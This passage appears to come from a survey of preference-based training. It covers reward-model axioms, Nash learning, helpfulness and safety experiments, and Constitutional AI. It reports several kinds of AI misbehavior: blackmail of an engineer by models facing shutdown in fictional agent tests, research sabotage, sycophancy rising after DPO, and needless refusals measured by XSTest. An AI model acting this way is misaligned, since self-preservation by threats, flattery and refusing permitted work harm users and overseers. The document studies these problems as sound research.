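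### Which voting axioms the method violates

Social choice theory, the study of collective decisions, judges voting rules by axioms, which are properties that a reasonable rule should have. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, applied two of them to reward models:

- **Pareto optimality.** If every rater prefers one response to another, it should get the higher score.
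- **Pairwise majority consistency.** If some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the scores should produce that ranking.

The example with 60% and 40% already violates the second axiom, because the majority ranking is A, B, C and the scores give B, A, C. Unrestricted scores do satisfy Pareto optimality when raters compare all pairs equally often, because a response that everyone prefers to another also has a higher average win rate.

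But a reward model has to score responses that no rater has seen, so it can't give every response an unrestricted score. Ge and colleagues studied models that compute the score as a weighted sum of fixed features, and proved that fitting these models with Bradley–Terry can violate both axioms. A small example based on their proof uses two features, detail and warmth. Three quarters of raters like both but give warmth three times as much weight as detail. The other quarter dislike detail and don't care about warmth. The feature values below are relative to response C.

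| | Detail | Warmth | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 2 | 1 | 1.40 |
| Response B | 1 | 1 | 0.84 |
| Response C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Response D | −0.01 | 0.005 | −0.004 |

Every rater prefers D to C, yet C gets the higher score. The fitted weights are 0.56 for detail and 0.28 for warmth, so D loses more for its missing detail than it gains for its warmth. The comparisons with A and B determine these weights almost entirely, because the features differ much more in those comparisons. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) describes this as a limited budget, over which large differences and common comparisons have the most influence.

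They also proved that the problem can still occur with more flexible models, whether the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree or comes from a small neural network with a fixed number of units. Their counterexample needs 8 responses for polynomials of degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. These are constructed worst cases and don't show how often a large reward model makes such mistakes. Because large groups of raters are rarely unanimous, Hollender and Kraiczy apply the axiom to a few written principles, treating each as a voter. A violation then means that a response can be both more helpful and less toxic than another and still score lower.

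Better data can help. If the comparisons cover all directions in the feature space evenly and the compared responses always differ by the same amount, a weighted sum respects every unanimous preference, including those between responses that nobody compared. It can still go against the majority, but Hollender and Kraiczy question whether that is bad. With two groups, following the majority would mean switching entirely from one group's values to the other's once the second group's share passed 50%.

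Ge and colleagues change the fitting rule instead. For each response, they count how many others it beats by majority vote. They then fill the ranking from the top, each time choosing the response with the highest count among those that a weighted sum can place there without violating a unanimous preference. This rule satisfies both axioms, but it requires knowing which response the majority prefers in every pair.

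Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, add a correction to each response's weighted sum and look for the smallest corrections that satisfy the axioms. The corrections don't carry over to new responses, so a developer can deploy only the weighted sum. On a dataset with several raters' judgments, the weighted sum from their method had 16% fewer axiom violations than one from ordinary Bradley–Terry fitting.

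The comparison with voting has limits. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a language model can write an enormous range of responses and keeps changing as developers collect data.

### Distributions instead of single scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each response. In one version, it outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$, and the chance that a rater prefers $a$ to $b$ is

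$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2 + s_b^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large spread indicates that something missing from the data affects how people judge the response.

They tested this on a public dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. The test used jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on all the data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25% of these prompts. A distributional model that rated each response by the bottom 1% of its predicted scores made this error for 13%, while its accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. These figures measure how the reward models scored answers, not how a chatbot trained with them would behave.

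The developer still has to turn the distribution into one number for training. Using the bottom of the range penalizes any response that divides people, whether the response is dangerous or people's tastes simply differ. The version with means and standard deviations also can't represent a cycle of preferences, because it always favors the response with the higher mean.

### Nash learning

Munos and colleagues drop the score altogether. Their preference model reads two responses together and predicts how often people would prefer the first, so it can learn that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The goal is a policy that no other policy beats on average:

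$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

This is a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy. With the three equal groups, a policy that always wrote A would lose two thirds of the time to one that always wrote C. At the equilibrium, both policies write each response a third of the time.

In training, the policy and an opponent each write a response, and the policy's reward is its predicted chance of winning. In one version, the opponent is a blend of the current policy and the reference model. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains that adding the usual KL penalty gives the game a single equilibrium.

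Munos and colleagues argue that this reflects the diversity of preferences better. If the groups make up 34%, 33% and 33% of raters, A gets a slightly higher score than the others, and a policy that only maximized the score would always write A. The Nash policy would write A, B and C 34%, 32% and 34% of the time. The difference is smaller in practice because ordinary RLHF also has a KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to the one it started from. A's score is only 0.03 above C's, so at β = 0.1 a policy that started with equal probabilities would write A, B and C 38%, 33% and 29% of the time.

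Nash learning doesn't protect minorities when a majority prefers the same response. In the example with 60% and 40%, the unpenalized equilibrium is always to write A, the last choice of 40% of raters, so the chatbot would never mention the Pell Grant. A majority of 51% would have the same effect. Nash learning also leaves developers without a score for filtering data or choosing quickly among many samples.

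### Separate scores for groups

*Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) instead treats each group's preferences as a separate objective and looks for policies that can't improve for one group without getting worse for another. Many policies usually qualify, including always mentioning the grant and never mentioning it, so someone still has to decide how much each group counts.

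Developers often don't know which groups of raters exist. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, argue that hidden differences between raters make rankings of three responses necessary. Suppose raters split evenly on every pair drawn from responses A, B and C. They might all be indifferent, or half might rank the responses A, B, C and the other half C, B, A. Anonymous comparisons of two responses would look the same in both cases, but rankings of all three would differ, because indifferent raters would produce all six possible orders and the two groups would produce only two.

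### Are preferences the right target?

These replacements still assume that people have preferences that a model can learn. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that even a perfect record of one careful person's choices would be the wrong target.

First, a person may have no preference between two options without finding them equally good. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to one with material security but no political freedom. If the options were equally good, a small improvement to one would decide the choice, but here it may not. A rater who has to choose will still pick one, and reward model training will count that pick as evidence about a score that doesn't exist. The classic theorem that justifies representing preferences by one number requires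 them to be complete and consistent, and Lambert judges in *Lecture 8* that essentially none of its conditions hold in RLHF.

Second, people construct preferences from reasons and values. A choice shows what someone preferred but not why, so it gives little guidance about new situations in which the same reasons might favor a different choice.

Preferences also change, sometimes because people learn and reflect, and sometimes because they adapt to addictive or oppressive surroundings. A system that satisfies someone's current preferences over a long period may shape those preferences, and the preferences alone can't determine which changes are acceptable.

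Finally, a user may want something a good assistant shouldn't do, such as make a hard personal choice for them or harm someone else. Pooling more people's choices doesn't fix this, because if most raters don't notice a form of discrimination, their combined choices won't count against it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that AI systems should follow standards suited to their role, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards.

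The main reply is that preferences can be a workable proxy, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept much of it. In narrow tasks such as planning a trip or solving homework problems, people are usually willing to trade one value against another, so a single score is reasonable. Raters also normally judge which response is more helpful or truthful, rather than which one they personally want, so their choices serve as data about a standard.

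This reply works well when people are judging one response to one request. It is weaker for an assistant that advises someone for years, because no comparison of two responses shows how that person's values will change.

### Personal instead of pooled preferences

Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, objects mainly to pooling different people's preferences. If 60% of raters like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats, a pooled model will favor directness and serve the minority badly, even though each person could have had the style they wanted. She proposes learning each user's preferences, either from past conversations or with a small set of added weights. On LaMP, a benchmark for personalized text tasks, she reports that personalized models did 15% to 30% better than non-personalized ones.

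One objection to personalization is that pooled models already satisfy hundreds of millions of people. Gârbacea replies that these users have never had a personalized model to compare with, and that average satisfaction hides the people whom pooled models serve badly. Another objection is that preferences are unstable. She answers that some, such as preferred style, are fairly stable, and that a system can treat changeable ones differently. That answer doesn't fully address the objection from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, which also applies to a perfectly accurate model of one person's preferences.

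Gârbacea acknowledges that a model that knows a user's weaknesses could manipulate them, and that one that always agrees with their views could isolate them from others or make it harder for them to change their minds. She therefore wants to personalize tone, length and technical level freely, add safeguards on sensitive topics, and keep factual accuracy and protection from harm the same for everyone.

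Within those limits, personal scores could help the low-income student, but only if the system learned about the student's situation. Someone who has never heard of the Pell Grant can't express a preference for reading about it, so the system would have to infer the student's finances from other conversations. Gârbacea lists that kind of inference among the privacy risks.

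## Training experiments on helpfulness

The most direct evidence that RLHF makes models more helpful comes from experiments published between 2017 and 2022, in which people usually judged the results. The models in those experiments are long obsolete, and newer reports often use language models as judges instead.

### Robots and games

Christiano and colleagues tested in 2017 whether an agent could learn a task from comparisons alone. They used eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games that already had a programmed reward. The agent was not given this reward, but the researchers used it to measure success. Contractors read one or two sentences about each task and then compared clips of the agent's behavior, taking three to five seconds per pair. For reference, the researchers also trained agents on the programmed reward, and on comparisons made by a program that always picked the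 clip with the higher reward.

With 700 comparisons per robot task, agents came close to those trained on the true reward, though their learning was less stable. Human answers ranged from half as useful as the program's answers to equally useful, depending on the task, except on a task with a four-legged robot, where they were more useful. The instructions for that task told contractors to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and this apparently guided learning better than the programmed bonus for standing upright.

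The Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons per game, agents improved on most games, and on a few they matched or beat agents trained on the true reward. In the racing game Enduro, an agent that acts at random rarely passes another car, so it learns little from the true reward at first. Contractors favored any progress toward passing, and the agent trained on their comparisons learned faster. In Q*bert, the agent trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

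People judged less than 1% of what the agents did. The researchers estimated that 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, close to the $25 they spent on computing for one Atari run. But the results with human feedback come from a single run per robot task, and one of the researchers supplied the comparisons for two of those tasks. The experiment's great advantage over those on open-ended text is that it had a true score, so its measure of success didn't depend on the raters' approval.

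### Summaries

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues applied RLHF to text summarization. They fine-tuned models on Reddit users' summaries of their own posts, collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries, and trained policies with PPO. Raters preferred the summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model to the original posters' summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. If raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, they would prefer the small RLHF model's summaries to the larger model's about 67% of the time.

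The RLHF models also wrote longer summaries, which can cover more of a post. After Stiennon and colleagues adjusted for length, raters' preference for the RLHF summaries over the posters' own fell by about five percentage points, but raters still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries about 65% of the time. Length accounted for about a third of that model's advantage over supervised training. In separate ratings on a seven-point scale, raters gave 45% of its summaries a perfect score for overall quality, compared with 20% for the supervised model of the same size and 23% for the posters' summaries. The largest improvement was in coverage of important information.

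The researchers then tested the models on news articles without training them further. The 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model scored almost as well as a model of the same size fine-tuned on news summaries, even though its summaries were about half as long. It also did much better than supervised models trained on the same Reddit posts, which suggests it had learned something general about summarizing. The news reference summaries were a low standard, though, since raters preferred the first three sentences of an article to its reference summary.

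Collecting the comparisons took thousands of hours, and the researchers couldn't afford an equivalent set of high-quality written summaries for the supervised models. The results therefore show that learning from comparisons works better than imitating Reddit users, but leave open whether an hour spent comparing summaries improves a model more than an hour spent writing them carefully.

### InstructGPT

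In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues extended the test to whatever tasks OpenAI's customers requested. They trained models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters and tested them on prompts from customers whose prompts weren't in the training data. The table shows how often raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to other versions of GPT-3 of the same size.

| Alternative | Raters preferred InstructGPT |
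|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% ± 3 |
| GPT-3 with examples in its prompt | 71% ± 4 |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on raters' example responses | 73% ± 2 |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN | 78% ± 4 |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0 | 79% ± 4 |

The third row is the most informative, because that model had learned from the raters' examples but not from their comparisons. FLAN and T0 are large collections of standard language tasks written as instructions. Ouyang and colleagues used about a million examples from each, but most of what customers wanted was unlike these tasks. About 57% of customers' prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18% for classification or question answering.

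Raters preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. They preferred it because it usually attempted the task in the prompt, not because it had more knowledge. The test prompts may have favored InstructGPT because customers had written them for earlier InstructGPT models, but the results were similar on prompts written for GPT-3.

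New raters, who had supplied no training data, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original raters did. The researchers also divided the original raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The reward models predicted the choices of the fifth group with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the groups they had learned from. The reward models had therefore learned more than the habits of particular people. But the new raters came from the same staffing companies as the original ones, so their preferences are weak evidence of what the wider public would prefer.

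On tasks such as summarization, where the response should use only information from the prompt, raters found invented facts in 21% of InstructGPT's responses and 41% of GPT-3's. This is stronger evidence than a general preference for one model's responses, because raters could check each response against the source. InstructGPT also gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that can lead models to repeat common misconceptions. However, the smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse on TruthfulQA than GPT-3 of the same size.

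InstructGPT still made obvious mistakes. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories and attributed them to "some experts". When asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that nobody could accurately predict the result. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this hedging arose partly because they had instructed raters to reward humility.

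### Retraining on new comparisons

Anthropic ran a similar experiment on conversations (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Raters talked to a 52-billion-parameter model about anything they liked and chose the more helpful and honest of two responses at each turn. The starting model had learned to behave as if its prompt contained example conversations with a good assistant. Raters preferred the RLHF models to this starting model, and preferred them more strongly after the researchers added comparisons of newer models' responses to the training data.

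The researchers called this last step iterated online training. Roughly every week for about five weeks, they added comparisons of the latest policy's responses to the existing data and trained a new reward model and policy. The starting model had produced few excellent responses, so the new comparisons were meant to teach the reward model to distinguish good responses from excellent ones. This is harder than comparing weaker responses, and the final reward model's accuracy at predicting raters' choices fell from 74% on responses from the starting model to 70% on responses selected with best-of-N and 67% on responses from the RLHF models.

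The first online models had about 20% more data than the earlier ones and better training settings, so Bai and colleagues ran a controlled test. They trained one policy on 44,000 comparisons of the starting model's responses, and another on 44,000 comparisons divided equally between the starting model, best-of-N and the RLHF models. All other settings were the same, and raters clearly preferred the second policy.

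This is good evidence that comparisons of better responses are more useful, but it doesn't isolate the effect of weekly retraining, because a third of the second dataset came from best-of-N. The researchers also thought their raters had probably improved during the project, in which case the later comparisons may have been more reliable as well as more relevant.

Collecting comparisons throughout training goes back to the 2017 experiments. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start, the reward model captured only part of the task. One agent playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and kept the same rally going indefinitely. Stiennon and colleagues collected comparisons in large batches rather than continuously and retrained after each batch, which made it easier to supervise their raters.

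RLHF makes a policy's responses less varied, so each new round of data collection risks comparing responses that are nearly alike. Bai and colleagues partly avoided this by giving raters several versions of the model at once, from different points in training.

### The alignment tax

Training a model to be a better assistant can make it worse at other things, a loss known as the alignment tax. Ouyang and colleagues found that PPO lowered GPT-3's scores on several standard tests. The affected tasks included answering questions about a passage (SQuAD and DROP), choosing the most plausible continuation of a text (HellaSwag), and translating French to English. The researchers worried that such losses would give developers a reason to use more capable models without this training.

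Their remedy was to mix some pretraining into each update. If $J(\pi)$ is the usual objective, with its reward and KL penalty, the policy instead maximizes

$$J(\pi) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{pretraining text}}\big[\log \pi(z)\big]$$

where $\gamma$ sets the weight on predicting ordinary text, $z$. This reduced the losses on every test and raised HellaSwag above GPT-3's original score, but the model still did worse than GPT-3 on DROP, translation and a later version of SQuAD. Raters liked its responses about as much as before.

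Increasing the KL penalty coefficient β worked less well than adding the pretraining term. It reduced the reward substantially and never fully restored the scores on DROP and SQuAD. A likely reason is that the penalty applies only to responses to the training prompts, while the pretraining term covers many other kinds of text.

Bai and colleagues found that RLHF's effect on standard test scores depended on the size of the model. It lowered small models' average scores. Their models with 13 and 52 billion parameters scored higher after RLHF when the prompt contained only the question, and about the same when it also included worked examples. The smaller models may have been at a disadvantage because nearly all the comparisons used in training were of responses from the 52-billion-parameter model.

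The larger models also got better at programming, although the comparisons contained very little code. The gain was modest, and adding a few examples to the original model's prompt worked slightly better. RLHF probably made it easier to get the model to use skills it already had.

### Approval and accuracy

These experiments show that people prefer the trained models' responses, but not that they are right to. Bai and colleagues told their raters that "lying isn't helpful", but didn't expect them to check many facts. The raters often chose responses containing web addresses that didn't work, an error they could have found with one click. A model that learns to include convincing links will win more comparisons in training, and also in the final evaluation if the raters there don't click either.

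The reward model can learn the same weakness. Bai and colleagues tested theirs on two human-written answers to a question about how US presidential elections work. In one, the writer admitted not knowing. The other was fluent and detailed but gave the total number of electors as 270, which is the number needed to win; the total is 538. The reward model gave the second answer a much higher score. It had been trained only on text by language models, so the unfamiliar style of human writing may have contributed to the error.

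Even an honest, careful rater may not know what the user needed. InstructGPT's raters had only the prompt to go by, so they didn't know where the response would appear. Ouyang and colleagues also point out that a customer's interests can differ from those of the people using its product. For example, a company might want a chatbot that keeps people on its platform as long as possible.

In a test by Bai and colleagues, raters preferred the final model's responses to those of professional writers about 57% of the time. The researchers warned that this might not hold for real tasks, and nobody in the test was trying to make the model fail.

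### What preference training adds now

Some open developers release a copy of their model after each stage of training, so other researchers can see what each stage changed. The order of the stages varies. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how post-training changes language models, uses the released copies of Apertus 1.5, which was trained with reinforcement learning before DPO, and Olmo 2, which was trained in the reverse order.

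The most detailed results come from *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on its open models. Unlike in the earlier experiments, no person chose between the responses. For the reasoning models, the preferred response always came from Qwen3 32B, a fairly strong model, and the rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B, a much weaker model from the same family. This approach, called delta learning, assumes that the larger model's response is usually better.

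The researchers tested whether a supervised model with 7 billion parameters learns more from pairs of better and worse responses than from the better responses alone. The model's average score on ten benchmarks was 70.3. Further fine-tuning on only the preferred responses lowered the average to 64.5, probably because the model had already learned from better examples. Training the original model with DPO on the same preferred responses, each paired with a weaker one, raised the average to 72.9. With DPO, a model can learn from the differences between two responses even when neither is worth imitating.

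A second experiment separated the effect of DPO from that of reinforcement learning, which used mostly verifiable rewards and some scores from a language model. The average scores were:

| | Without reinforcement learning | With reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| **Without DPO** | 70.1 | 71.9 |
| **With DPO** | 72.7 | 74.1 |

DPO added 2.6 points without reinforcement learning and 2.2 points with it, so the two stages improved the model in largely separate ways. The differences are small, and each score comes from a single evaluation run. DPO also made the model slightly worse at following precise instructions, such as a word limit, but reinforcement learning then more than reversed that loss.

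The effects were larger for Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct, a model that answers without writing out its reasoning first. Its scores after each stage included:

| | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat (AlpacaEval 2) | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| Competition math (AIME 2024) | 12.7 | 35.2 | 67.8 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 35.4 | 49.6 | 54.7 |
| Precise instructions (IFBench) | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 |

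DPO helped with math and programming as well as chat. Reinforcement learning then improved the skills that a program can check but lowered the model's chat score by about ten points. This is the reverse of an alignment tax, because training for other skills made the model a less appealing assistant. Ettinger and colleagues saw the same trade-off in a smaller reasoning model when they rewarded it only for following precise instructions. Mixing in chat prompts scored by a language model prevented the loss in that model.

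AlpacaEval 2 corrects for length, but it uses a language model to compare responses, so its scores are weaker evidence about what people want than the choices of InstructGPT's human raters. This is true even though Olmo 3 is a far better model than InstructGPT.

Preference training can also add unintended habits. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often models agree with a user at the expense of accuracy. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the rate more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning. No human rater had rewarded flattery in the DPO data, which combined 125,000 delta-learning pairs, 125,000 pairs judged by GPT-4.1 and 10,000 synthetic conversations. Training on the delta-learning pairs alone produced more sycophancy than training on the GPT-4.1 pairs alone.

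## Training experiments on safety

Training a model to follow instructions can also make it better at following harmful ones. Ouyang and colleagues, who had put helpfulness first in training, tested InstructGPT on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of text openings that can lead a language model to write insults or slurs. When the prompt also asked for respectful language, InstructGPT wrote about 25% fewer toxic continuations than GPT-3. Without that request, the two models were about equally toxic. When the prompt asked for toxic language, InstructGPT's text was much more toxic than GPT-3's.

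The training didn't reduce bias either. Ouyang and colleagues measured bias with pairs of sentences that differ only in a detail such as gender. An unbiased model would give both sentences the same probability, for an entropy of 1 bit, while an 80–20 split gives 0.72. InstructGPT scored about the same as GPT-3, and lower when the prompt included an instruction to be respectful. Its preferences didn't consistently follow stereotypes, so the lower entropy may partly reflect a general increase in confidence. Bai and colleagues found that RLHF made their models write more positively about every racial and religious group they tested, but they couldn't tell whether the differences between groups had shrunk. Their large models had gender biases very similar to those of the underlying language models.

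### Teaching refusal with comparisons

To train against harm directly, Bai and colleagues collected a second kind of comparison through red-teaming, in which raters tried to provoke the model into harmful behavior, such as helping to plan a bank robbery. At each turn, raters picked the more harmful of two responses, and the conversation continued from that one. The reward model then learned to score the other response higher. In an early version, raters had to pick the less harmful response while still trying to provoke harm, and these conflicting goals sometimes confused them.

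The main dataset had about 44,000 red-teaming comparisons and 96,000 comparisons for helpfulness. Raters used their own judgment about what counted as harmful.

Helpfulness comparisons and red-teaming comparisons often favor opposite responses. When a user asks for help planning a robbery, for example, the more helpful response is usually the more harmful one. A reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons did much worse than chance at picking the less harmful response, and one trained only on red-teaming comparisons did much worse than chance at picking the more helpful one. A reward model trained on both has to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, and larger models did this better. When the researchers gave red-teaming comparisons ten times as much weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for a model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% for one with 52 billion.

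Policies trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were much harder to provoke into harmful replies than policies trained only for helpfulness. But many early versions gave the same exaggerated reply to anything sensitive, such as recommending therapy to a user who expressed any displeasure. A policy can earn a high harmlessness score just by recognizing a risky request and replying "I can't answer that", which is easier to learn than being helpful.

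Bai and colleagues also blamed their instructions to raters. Each conversation continued from the more harmful response, so the data contained few examples of a good reply to someone who persists with a harmful request, such as explaining the danger or trying to talk the person out of the plan. As a result, the model learned what to avoid but not what to do instead. The researchers partly fixed the problem by using more helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning, and they advised others to have raters choose the better response.

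### Measuring needless refusal

Developers also measure how often a model refuses harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on a test that counts only harmful answers. XSTest, a 2023 test, contains 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as "How do I kill a Python process?", which asks how to stop a computer program. Another 200 prompts are similar but unsafe, so a model that reacts only to words like "kill" will fail on one set or the other.

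Llama 2's largest chat model, released that year, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts with Meta's default instructions and 14% without them, so training was only part of the cause. Refusal rates also depend on which prompts are tested. In Meta's own tests, refusals of harmless prompts that sounded risky rose from 15% to 27% as Meta increased the share of safety data in training, while refusals of ordinary requests stayed around 0.05% or lower. Needless refusals have since become less common. Anthropic reported that its Claude 4 models of 2025 refused fewer than 1% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, although it used its own prompts, which may be easier than XSTest's.

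Refusals lose votes on LMArena, a site where users compare chatbots. Training on such votes without separate safety data may therefore make a model less likely to refuse requests that its developer wants it to refuse.

### Keeping safety scores separate

If one score covers both helpfulness and safety, a harmful response can still score well by being helpful. Suppose separate reward models give a detailed robbery plan 0.95 for helpfulness and 0.05 for safety, and give a refusal 0.10 and 0.90. Averaging the two scores gives each response 0.50.

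Meta avoided this in Llama 2 by training two reward models and switching between them:

$$R(x, y) = \begin{cases} R_{\text{safety}}(x, y) & \text{if } x \text{ is a risky prompt or } R_{\text{safety}}(x, y) < 0.15 \\ R_{\text{helpful}}(x, y) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If Meta had marked the robbery prompt as risky, the plan would get 0.05 and the refusal 0.90. If Meta had not marked it, the plan would still get 0.05, but the refusal would get its helpfulness score of 0.10, so training would do little to push the policy toward refusing. On Meta's test data, 89% of the responses below the threshold of 0.15 were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of all unsafe responses. The rule therefore depends heavily on Meta marking risky prompts correctly.

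Safe RLHF, a method that researchers at Peking University published in 2023, treats safety as a constraint. Raters judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, so they never have to weigh one against the other. They also label each response as harmful or safe. A cost model, $C$, learns from both kinds of judgment:

$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(C(y_h) - C(y_s)\big) + \log \sigma\big(s_h C(y_h)\big) + \log \sigma\big(s_s C(y_s)\big)\big]$$

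Here $y_h$ is the more harmful response and $y_s$ the less harmful one. The signs $s_h$ and $s_s$ are +1 for a response that the rater labeled harmful and −1 for one labeled safe. The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, which leaves the level of the scores undetermined. The other two terms fix the level by pushing the scores of harmful responses above zero and those of safe responses below it.

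The policy then maximizes its average reward while keeping its average cost at or below zero. In practice, it trains on $r - \lambda C$, and the weight $\lambda$ rises when the average cost is above zero and falls when it is below zero. Suppose a harmful response has a reward of 3 and a cost of 2, and a refusal has a reward of 0 and a cost of −1. At $\lambda = 1$ both score 1, but at $\lambda = 2$ the harmful response scores −1 and the refusal scores 2.

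After three rounds of this training, the share of harmful responses from a model with 7 billion parameters fell from 53% to 2.5% on the researchers' test prompts. Human raters also found it more helpful than the original model, with a rating difference that corresponds to preferring it in 89% of comparisons. The original was a weak assistant, which made it easier to improve on both goals at once. The constraint limits only the average cost, so 99 responses with a cost of −1 would offset one disastrous response with a cost of 90.

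OpenAI's rule-based rewards (2024) use explicit rules in place of most human judgments about safety. OpenAI had found that raters with incomplete instructions relied on their own habits. For example, they favored replies to suicidal users that gave a US hotline number, which is no help to people elsewhere. With rule-based rewards, developers first decide how the model should respond to each type of request. They then break the desired behavior into simple statements, such as "the response contains a brief apology" or "the response judges the user". A language model estimates the probability $\phi_i$ that each statement is true, and the total reward is

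$$R(x, y) = r_{\text{helpful}}(x, y) + \sum_i w_i\, \phi_i(x, y)$$

OpenAI fitted the weights $w_i$ on a small set of artificial responses whose correct order followed from the rules. It evaluated the method using the harmonic mean of the share of unsafe requests that the model handled safely and the share of safe requests that it didn't refuse. This mean is low if either share is low, so a perfectly safe model that refuses half of all harmless requests would score only 67. The model with rule-based rewards scored 97.1, compared with 91.7 for one trained on human safety comparisons. Rules work best when developers can specify the right behavior in advance, as they can for the form of a refusal. They help less with questions such as whether a piece of chemistry advice is dangerous.

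### Constitutional AI

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) removed human judgments of harm from the training data. The researchers wrote 16 short principles, which a language model applied in two stages.

**Critique and revision.** The researchers gave red-teaming prompts, such as a request for help getting into a neighbor's wifi, to a model trained only for helpfulness. The model might suggest an app. They then told it to criticize its answer according to a randomly chosen principle and to rewrite the answer accordingly. The revision might warn that getting into the wifi invades the neighbor's privacy and may be illegal. The researchers repeated the critique and revision four times for each of about 183,000 prompts, with a new random principle each time. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions and on ordinary helpful responses.

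**AI comparisons.** The fine-tuned model writes two responses to each red-teaming prompt. A second language model reads them together with one of the principles, such as choosing the response that a wise, ethical and polite person would be more likely to give. The probabilities it assigns to the two responses become the label. The researchers combined about 183,000 AI comparisons with 135,000 human comparisons for helpfulness, and trained a reward model and a policy in the usual way.

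In one version, the second model wrote out its reasoning before choosing. This pushed its probabilities close to 0% or 100% for almost every choice, and policies trained on those labels gave more extreme responses. Limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60% worked best. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 60% preference corresponds to a score gap of 0.4, while a 99% preference corresponds to 4.6. The limit therefore reduced the reward for making an already safe response sound even more cautious.

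In tests with human raters, the resulting models were less harmful than similarly helpful models that had learned from human judgments of harm. They were also almost never evasive, and usually explained their objections to a request. But the test conditions favored the new method, because raters were told to prefer a thoughtful response to an evasive one when both were harmless, while the older human comparisons used to train the competing models had probably rewarded evasion. The experiment shows that AI feedback can replace human judgments of harm, but not that it would have worked better than human judgments collected under the same instructions.

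Overtraining led some models to scold users or add stock reassurance, such as "you are valued, valid, and cared for", to most replies to red-teaming prompts. Bai and colleagues reduced this by rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction. With human comparisons, they would have had to instruct raters again and collect new data. A short list of principles is also easier for outsiders to examine than tens of thousands of judgments, although the researchers said they had improvised these principles.

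### Whether safety training carries over

No training set covers every situation, and users can often get around trained refusals with prompts that the training didn't cover. A newer problem is that models now act as agents that read email, run programs and use other tools with little supervision. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes behaved badly when acting as agents in fictional tests. In one test, the model learned that an engineer planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and some models blackmailed the engineer.

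Nearly all the RLHF data for Claude 4's safety training was ordinary chat without tools. The researchers concluded that this training hadn't taught the model to behave as an agent, so it fell back on patterns from its pretraining data, which includes many stories about dangerous AI. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude, which suggests that the model's good behavior was partly tied to the Claude character.

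They then tried different kinds of additional supervised training on Claude Sonnet 4. The table shows how often the model misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Additional training | Misbehavior |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also reasons about its values (about 30 million tokens) | 3% |
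| The same, with more data (85 million tokens) | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas (3 million tokens) | About 1% |

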